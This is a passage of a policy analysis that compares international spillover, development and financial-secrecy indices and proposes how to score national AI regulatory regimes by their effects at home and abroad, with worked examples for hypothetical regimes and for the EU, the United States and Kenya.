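The background paper is a useful guide, but SDSN led the paper and had an incentive to judge its own index favorably. Several of the paper's proposals for future research would also involve SDSN.

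### Scoring effort instead of harm

The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington and London, has published the Commitment to Development Index since 2003. It grades about 40 mostly rich or large economies on policies that affect poorer countries, including aid, trade, migration, security and the environment. A government loses points for tariffs on clothing from poor countries. The index scores aid relative to the size of the donor's economy, and gives less credit if the recipient has to spend it with the donor country's companies.

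Sweden came first in the 2021 edition but 144th for spillovers in 2024. Both results can be right, because the Swedish government gives a great deal of aid while Swedish households consume a lot of goods whose production does damage elsewhere. The Center's approach is usually fairer for judging a government, since ministers control aid and tariffs much more directly than what households buy. But it doesn't measure policy alone, because its environmental part includes outcomes such as emissions.

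The Spillover Index counts all exports of major conventional weapons against the seller, while the Commitment to Development Index considers who the buyer is. A country that arms Ukraine therefore loses points on the Spillover Index, although the Sustainable Development Report says that the indicator is meant to track progress towards disarmament in general, not to judge policies in that war.

Critics have objected that the Center had no good reason to give aid, trade and the other policy areas equal weight. Chowdhury and Squire tested this in *Setting Weights for Aggregate Indices* (2006) by asking development researchers around the world for their own weights. The resulting ranking was close to the original, which is reassuring about the weights. But it doesn't show that a high-scoring country's policies help anyone in a poor country, because the researchers were also only giving their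 opinions.

### The Financial Secrecy Index

The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, has published the Financial Secrecy Index since 2009. The index concerns hidden money, which nobody can add up directly, so it combines two things people can observe: how much secrecy a country's rules allow and how much financial business the country does with foreigners.

The secrecy score, S, runs from 0 to 100. Since 2018 it has been the average of 20 indicators, such as whether the public can find out who owns a company and whether banks report foreign clients to their home tax authorities. The country's share of the world's exports of financial services is g. The index is

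S³ × ∛g / 100

In 2018 Switzerland had a secrecy score of 76.45 and 4.5% of the market. The cube of 76.45 is about 446,800 and the cube root of 0.045 is about 0.356, which gives an index value of about 1,590, the highest that year. The United States was second with about 1,300. It had a much lower secrecy score, 59.83, but 22.3% of the market.

*The Financial Secrecy Index* (Cobham, Janský and Meinzer, 2015) explains that the index cubes the secrecy score and takes the cube root of market share because market shares vary much more than secrecy scores. Market shares range from a tiny fraction of a percent to more than 20%, so they would otherwise dominate the index. With this formula, a 10% higher secrecy score raises the index by 33%, while a 10% larger market share raises it by only 3%.

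The adjustment is reasonable, but its strength isn't based on evidence about harm. If we multiplied secrecy by market share instead, the United States would score almost four times as high as Switzerland. Such an arbitrary choice is more acceptable in a ranking for the public than in an estimate of damage.

Large countries sometimes complain that the Financial Secrecy Index ranks them above notorious tax havens. The Tax Justice Network, which publishes the index, answers that it measures how much each place contributes to financial secrecy worldwide, not just how secretive the place is. An island with a secrecy score of 90 and a thousandth of a percent of the market for cross-border financial services would score only about 157. This is a good answer, because if many people hid money on the island, its market share would be larger.

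### Size, causes and missing data

The three indices treat country size differently. The Spillover Index mostly counts harm per person, the Commitment to Development Index mostly adjusts for the size of the economy or population, and the Financial Secrecy Index counts a country's share of the world total. If a country of 6 million people does 10 units of harm per person and a country of 1.4 billion does 1 unit per person, the small country does ten times as much harm per person, but the large one does about 23 times as much in total. Harm per person is better for judging whether a country behaves well for its size, and total harm is better for deciding where a change would help most.

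None of the three compares a country's effects with what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the Dutch stopped buying Bangladeshi shirts, the factory might sell them to Germans instead, and the harm would continue even though the Dutch footprint fell by the full amount. The Commitment to Development Index comes closer to measuring what a government causes because it scores the government's own policies, but it relies on the assumption that those policies work.

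The same problem can make the Financial Secrecy Index look better when nothing has improved. If two countries both had Switzerland's 2018 figures, their combined value would be about 3,180. If one then reformed and all of its business moved to the other, the second country would have 9% of the market, but its value would rise only to about 2,000 because the index uses the cube root of market share. The combined value would fall by 37%, although the same money would be just as well hidden as before. A regulator can still use the index to see where secrecy is concentrated, but adding up its values would hide displacement.

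Missing data can also help the worst offenders avoid a bad score. SDSN generally doesn't fill gaps with estimates, and its main index normally leaves out countries that lack more than a fifth of the data. In the 2024 spillover ranking, 26 UN members have no score, including North Korea, Liechtenstein and Monaco. The Cayman Islands don't appear at all because they are a British territory, not a UN member. The Financial Secrecy Index covers them, and it generally treats missing information about a country's rules as a sign of secrecy, which gives governments a reason to publish. That rule is harsh on poor countries whose tax offices lack the time to answer questionnaires, but it suits an index of secrecy. The Commitment to Development Index avoids much of the problem by covering fewer countries, most of which publish plenty of statistics.

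The Spillover Index has no indicator for air and water pollution that crosses borders, because it is hard to tell which country the pollution came from. The Dutch paper also notes that the OECD counts migration and knowledge transfers as spillovers, while SDSN's classification omits both. Knowledge transfer is the category closest to publishing an AI model. The Tax Justice Network's approach is more useful when harm can't be seen, because rules and market shares can show where it is likely to occur. But this approach measures the opportunity for harm, so it also counts honest business, and most exports of financial services are legal.

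### Whether rankings change what governments do

The best evidence that rankings can change policy comes from indices on subjects other than AI. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries became more likely to criminalize human trafficking after the US State Department began covering them in its annual trafficking report. The State Department can also follow a bad rating with aid cuts, so shame was not the only pressure on these countries.

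The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries on how easy it was to run a company, had no such sanctions. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that the report still led governments to change their rules, partly because they expected investors to read it. India set out to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Governments cared so much about the ranking that they pressured the people who compiled it. In 2021 the World Bank ended the report after investigations into changes to the data for China and several other countries.

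Governments have begun to set similar targets for SDSN's main index. In January 2026 Vietnam's government adopted a resolution to reach the top 50, according to the *Europe Sustainable Development Report 2026*. Vietnam was 58th that year. The main index and the spillover index are negatively correlated, so a country that rises in the main one by growing richer could easily fall in the other. Vietnam has set no comparable target for its spillover rank.

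Governments read the Spillover Index, but there is little sign that it has changed their decisions. *Understanding and Measuring International Spillovers* reports that a 2022 European Parliament resolution featured SDSN's work on spillovers, and that governments use this work in their progress reports to the UN. The Dutch foreign ministry asked for this background paper after the Netherlands ranked 162nd. But the paper also says that the Netherlands recently abandoned its aim of halving its ecological footprint by 2050. Aid counts towards a rich country's spillover score, yet most European countries cut aid as a share of national income in 2024, and Germany cut it the most. These governments might have done even less without the index, but nobody has shown this.

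Financial secrecy has declined in some countries, though the Financial Secrecy Index was probably not the main reason. Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy after American prosecutors pursued the bank UBS and the United States threatened to tax foreign banks' American income if they did not report American clients. The United States ranked worst in the index in 2022. In March 2025 its Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to tell the government who owned them.

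## Scoring an AI regime with its effects abroad included

A score for AI regimes can borrow methods from these indices, but it also needs a baseline. In several channels nobody can observe the harm itself, so an analyst has to find observable proxies that probably change with it.

### What to observe in each channel

The table suggests indicators for a safety rule in a country with AI developers. As before, a positive sign means that risk falls.

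| Channel | What to observe | Baseline | Likely sign | Confidence in the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home effect (H) | Releases that developers changed or delayed after a required test; time taken to contain incidents | What developers already did voluntarily | Positive | Medium |
| Displacement (D) | Location of new training clusters and research staff; customers who switch to foreign providers | Moves companies would have made anyway | Zero or slightly negative | Medium |
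| Adoption (A) | Unusual details that foreign laws share with the rule; safety measures that companies also apply elsewhere | Laws and practices that would have existed anyway | Positive | Medium for frontier models, low for other uses |
| Released models (M) | How far the country's open models exceed others at dangerous tasks; how easily users can remove safeguards | The best open models without the country's releases | Positive if the rule holds back a uniquely dangerous model, otherwise near zero | Low |
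| Lead (L) | Months of delay to research and to release; thefts of models and methods | The same race without the rule | Slightly negative for testing rules, perhaps positive for security rules | Low |
| Rivals' response (R) | Reasons rivals give for changing their own rules; changes in their pace of training | Rivals' earlier plans | Unknown | Very low |

The indicators under H count releases that were changed because of a test, since a test that never changes a release may have no effect. They leave out the number of reported incidents, because a country that makes companies report accidents will record more of them than a country that doesn't. Under D, new clusters are more informative than existing ones, because a company that dislikes a rule will probably build new clusters elsewhere before it closes the ones it has.

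A little evidence about R comes from people who played a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, and that players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If governments behaved the same way, a leader's restraint might calm its rival, which would see less recklessness to react to and be less far behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a follower may become more reckless when it gets a chance to win. The players weren't governments, and a leader that lost its lead might become reckless itself. The experiment is a reason to allow for a positive R as well as a negative one, but not to assume either.

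### Weights and sensitivity tests

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building an index, from developing a theory of what it measures to deciding how to present it. According to the handbook, weights are value judgements, whatever method produces them.

If an analyst can express all six channels in points of risk, the only weight needed is w, the weight on foreigners. But nobody observes points of risk directly, so someone has to estimate how many points a month's delay or a copied law is worth. Because these estimates act as weights on the channels, the analyst should publish them.

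The usual alternative is to put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 and take the average. This is no more neutral, because it gives more weight to channels with more indicators. If H has four indicators and the other five channels have one each, H gets 44% of the total weight. The handbook also warns against dropping an indicator just because it is highly correlated with another, since the two may still measure different things. For example, delayed releases and lost customers may rise together but affect risk in different ways.

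The OECD handbook points out that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easiest to measure. Here that would be H, so the global score would end up close to the narrow domestic one. Doubts about R should widen the range of the result instead of reducing R's weight.

The analyst must also decide whether a good result can make up for a bad one. Adding two effects makes sense when they change the same people's risk, but adding scores for a government's conduct makes less sense. Suppose a country scores 100 for testing models at home and 1 for warning other countries about accidents. The ordinary average is 50.5, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 10. The handbook suggests geometric means for index builders who want to limit how far a good score can offset a bad one. They don't work for the six channels, because some of those effects are negative.

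The handbook's method is to calculate a score, then vary the choices behind it, such as the indicators, the treatment of missing data and the weights, to see how much each country's rank changes. If a regime ranks anywhere from second to ninth under reasonable choices, the index should report that range.

### Regimes A and B

Regime A cuts harm to its own residents by 10 points but raises harm to foreigners by 7. Displacement accounts for 4 of the 7 points, and a rival that speeds up accounts for the other 3. Regime B cuts harm to residents by 6 points and harm to foreigners by 4, perhaps because companies apply its rules abroad. With a foreign weight of w, the scores are

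A = 10 − 7w

B = 6 + 4w

Regime B overtakes A at w = 4/11, or about 0.36. If the rival instead slows down in response to A, cutting harm abroad by 3 points, A's net harm to foreigners is 1 point. A's score is then 10 − w, and B doesn't overtake it until w = 0.8.

| Foreign weight w | A if the rival speeds up | A if the rival doesn't react | A if the rival slows down | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
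| 0.25 | 8.25 | 9 | 9.75 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 7 | 9.25 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

A government that sets w below 0.36 should prefer A, and one that sets it above 0.8 should prefer B, however the rival reacts. The argument about the rival's reaction affects the choice only for governments that set w between those values.

Which of the two unknowns matters more depends on how widely the rival's effect could vary. Suppose the foreign weight, w, could be anything from 0 to 1 and the rival's effect anything from −3 to 3, with all values equally likely. A beats B in about 53% of the combinations, which is too close to call. The foreign weight accounts for 84% of the variance in the gap between the two scores, the rival's effect for 12%, and the two in combination for the rest. In this case, people who disagree about the ranking probably disagree about ethics more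 than about the rival. But if the rival's effect could be anything from −10 to 10, it would account for 51% of the variance and the foreign weight for 32%.

The domestic scores of 10 and 6 must already include any harm from abroad that reaches residents. If each point of harm or benefit to foreigners caused a further 0.4 points of the same to residents, A's benefit at home would fall from 10 to 7.2, and B's would rise from 6 to 7.6. Even a government that cared only about its residents would then choose B.

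### Scoring conduct when nobody can see the outcome

It could take years to find out how a rule affected a rival, and nobody may ever know which catastrophes it prevented. An analyst can still check how a government behaves towards people abroad. For example, does it:

- warn other governments promptly about serious incidents?
- have the power to stop a domestic developer that endangers people abroad?
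- make developers test an open model with its safeguards removed before they publish it?
- require developers to protect unreleased models from theft?
- let other countries check what it says about its own developers?

Some of these data already exist. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that 7 of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises. Only 6 had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and only 5 for a group of tasks that includes governing open-source AI, but 14 had them for taking part in international bodies and common standards. Joining a body is evidently easier than setting up a system to warn its other members, so an index should give countries credit for the warnings they send rather than for membership.

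The last question on the list matters because a rival may hold back only if it can check that the other side does too. Gan studies a pause that two countries agree to and monitor. Because their stocks of chips keep growing, each country would have less and less time to respond if the other cheated. In his example, the pause can last 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, they can't sustain one at all. The numbers are illustrative, but they are some reason to give a government credit for making its developers declare their chips and accept audits, even before any agreement exists.

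Missing information needs its own scoring rule. Prabhakar and colleagues give the lowest mark only when a defined search shows that a provision is absent. If the search is inconclusive, they leave the item out of the average and report how much of the framework they could score. Suppose a country gets marks of 5, 4 and 3 on three items, and two more can't be scored. Its average is 4, with 60% coverage. Treating the two missing items as absent and giving each a 1 would lower the average to 2.8.

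This method is fair to a poor country whose documents are hard to find or translate, but too generous to a government that hosts frontier developers and refuses to say how it supervises them. Silence should count against such a government, as it does in the Financial Secrecy Index. The method also doesn't work for the six channels, where a missing R would count as zero. The sum needs a range for R instead.

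An index should sometimes leave out a country. *The Commitment to Development Index* (Wickstead and Mitchell, 2025) omits Russia and Israel because the index could not capture the effects of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In the previous edition, Wickstead and Mitchell had adjusted Russia's score in ways they now call "a little ad hoc". An AI index would face the same problem with a country that regulated its chatbots carefully while secretly running a dangerous military programme. It would be better to describe what is known about that country than to rank it highly for regulating its chatbots.

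### The EU, the United States and Kenya

The EU's regime probably reduces catastrophic risk at home, but only slightly, because few frontier developers work there. Its best claim to credit is A. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU is the only one of their 20 jurisdictions with binding, economy-wide law in all four areas of general-purpose AI governance they examined, and several American developers have aligned with parts of its Code of Practice.

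Displacement from the EU is probably slightly negative, since startups have moved headquarters to America but kept most of their research in Europe. M may be slightly positive because the strictest duties also cover powerful open models. There is no good evidence on the sign of L or R. The EU's total is therefore probably positive, and a score that counted only domestic effects would miss most of it.

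For the United States, the evidence doesn't show whether the total is positive or negative. The home effect is probably positive because of state laws such as SB 53, unless a federal law blocks them. D is probably close to zero for frontier developers, who depend on American chips and money.

The other American channels have mixed effects. California's threshold may have influenced South Korea's, but American pressure may have contributed to the EU's delay. Exempting open models from voluntary tests could increase risk, though perhaps not by much while Chinese open models are better. Chip controls probably help L but hurt R, and no Chinese decision so far shows whether R is positive or negative overall.

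Kenya has no frontier developers that its rules could displace, and it has no lead to lose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that most nations cannot train or host frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya has general AI instruments in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. The regime's effect on catastrophic risk at home is therefore close to zero, as are M, L and R. Its effect on fraud or faulty medical advice depends on whether anyone follows the guidance.

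Kenya could still reduce risk abroad a little. Its police could pursue gangs that use AI to defraud foreigners, and its researchers could test whether models refuse dangerous requests in Swahili as reliably as in English. If the researchers reported a flaw to the developer, users everywhere might benefit.

Countries without frontier developers also differ from one another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) compares Spain with Chile. Spain has limited capacity to build frontier models but is part of the EU's regulatory system, so it can help write rules that bind American companies. Chile's AI policy is advanced for the region, but the country has limited capacity to carry it out and can mainly set an example for its neighbours.

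### Total effect or effort relative to capacity

Suppose a large country could cut global risk by 30 points but cuts it by only 3, while a small country could cut it by 0.1 points and cuts it by 0.08. The large country reduces risk by nearly 40 times as much, but it achieves only 10% of the reduction it could, compared with 80% for the small country.

Total effect, like total harm, shows where a new law would help most. If the large country used another 10% of its capacity, the effect would be 30 times the most the small one could achieve. Scoring effort relative to capacity is fairer to governments. It also gives ministers in small countries a reason to read the index, because a score based on total effect would put them near zero whatever they did.

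The Commitment to Development Index mostly measures effort. Devex reports that the United States came 26th in an earlier edition despite being the largest aid donor in absolute terms, partly because its aid was small relative to its economy. It fell to 28th of 38 in the latest edition, according to Pakistan Today's *World’s richest nations are pulling back from global development efforts, study show*.

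Wickstead and Mitchell also publish scores adjusted for income. They fit a line to countries' scores against their average incomes, then measure how far each country is above or below it. On development finance, South Africa is 0.65 points above the line and Switzerland 0.84 points below it, although Switzerland's unadjusted score is higher.

This method wouldn't work well for frontier AI. The United States and China dominate the field so heavily that they would largely determine the line meant to show what to expect of them. If both governments were careless, the method would treat that as normal.

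An analyst could instead list what each government can do and check how much of it the government does. The American list would include controls on chip exports, supervision of frontier laboratories and tests before release. The EU's would include conditions for access to its market, and Kenya's would include policing and reports of misuse. Someone still has to judge what each government can do, and governments will tend to understate it. Their own decisions also change what they can do. A Gulf state that attracts large data centres gains the power to inspect them, so its list should grow as the data centres open.

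The index should show total effect and relative effort side by side. In a combined score, a very good result for a tiny country could offset a very bad one for a country that hosts half the world's frontier developers.

### Objections to counting effects abroad

Nobody knows enough about AI races to score R, but that doesn't always prevent a decision. In the example of A and B, many governments could choose without knowing R. When the plausible range of R changes the ranking, the index should report a tie. Some related effects are much easier to estimate than R. A developer can document how many weeks a test delayed a release, even if nobody knows how Beijing will respond.

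A more political objection is that any government could use a global score as an excuse not to regulate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

Publishing the home and foreign results separately makes this harder. An official who predicted a backlash from China would have to admit that the rule protects residents from domestic AI, then defend a specific number for the backlash. In the example, A cuts harm at home by 10 points and adds 4 abroad through displacement. Even if harm to foreigners counts fully, the rival's reaction has to add more than 6 points abroad before A is worse than no rule. If it counts half, the threshold is 16. The official should also have to say in advance what would confirm the prediction, such as Chinese companies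 speeding up training within a year and citing the American delay.

Even if a prediction of backlash is correct, it may be a reason to choose a different rule rather than give up on regulation. B protects residents without provoking anyone. In Gan's model of the American lead, a risk ceiling made the world less safe, but some other limits on the same developers made it safer.

Marking a country down because its rival behaves recklessly is unfair as a judgment of blame, so the conduct score leaves the rival's reaction out. An index could also publish the effects without R, in which case Regime A would score 10 − 4w and B would overtake it at w = 0.5. But the country must then also give up credit for a rival's restraint. A minister choosing between two laws still needs the version with R, because people will suffer the consequences of a foreseeable reaction whoever is to blame.

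Finally, governments will try to game the index. They could exaggerate how reckless their companies would have been without the law, or set up an office for warning foreign governments but never use it. They could also pressure the people who compile the scores, as several did with the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. The OECD handbook warns that index builders can cheat too, by choosing a method that supports the policy they want.

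Prabhakar and colleagues' procedure guards fairly well against cheating by the evaluator, who fixes the list of laws and the search method before scoring and cites a provision for every mark. An evaluator who wants to use unusual weights must declare and justify them beforehand, and also publish the result with the standard weights. An AI index could fix its baselines in the same way, for instance by recording what each developer did about safety in the month before the government proposed the law.

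A government could still write laws to please the scorers. Changing the indicators often would make that harder, but then nobody could compare scores from one year to the next. A better defence is to rely on facts that the government doesn't supply. Independent testers can download an open model and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Foreign agencies can say whether a warning reached them and whether it came early enough to be useful.
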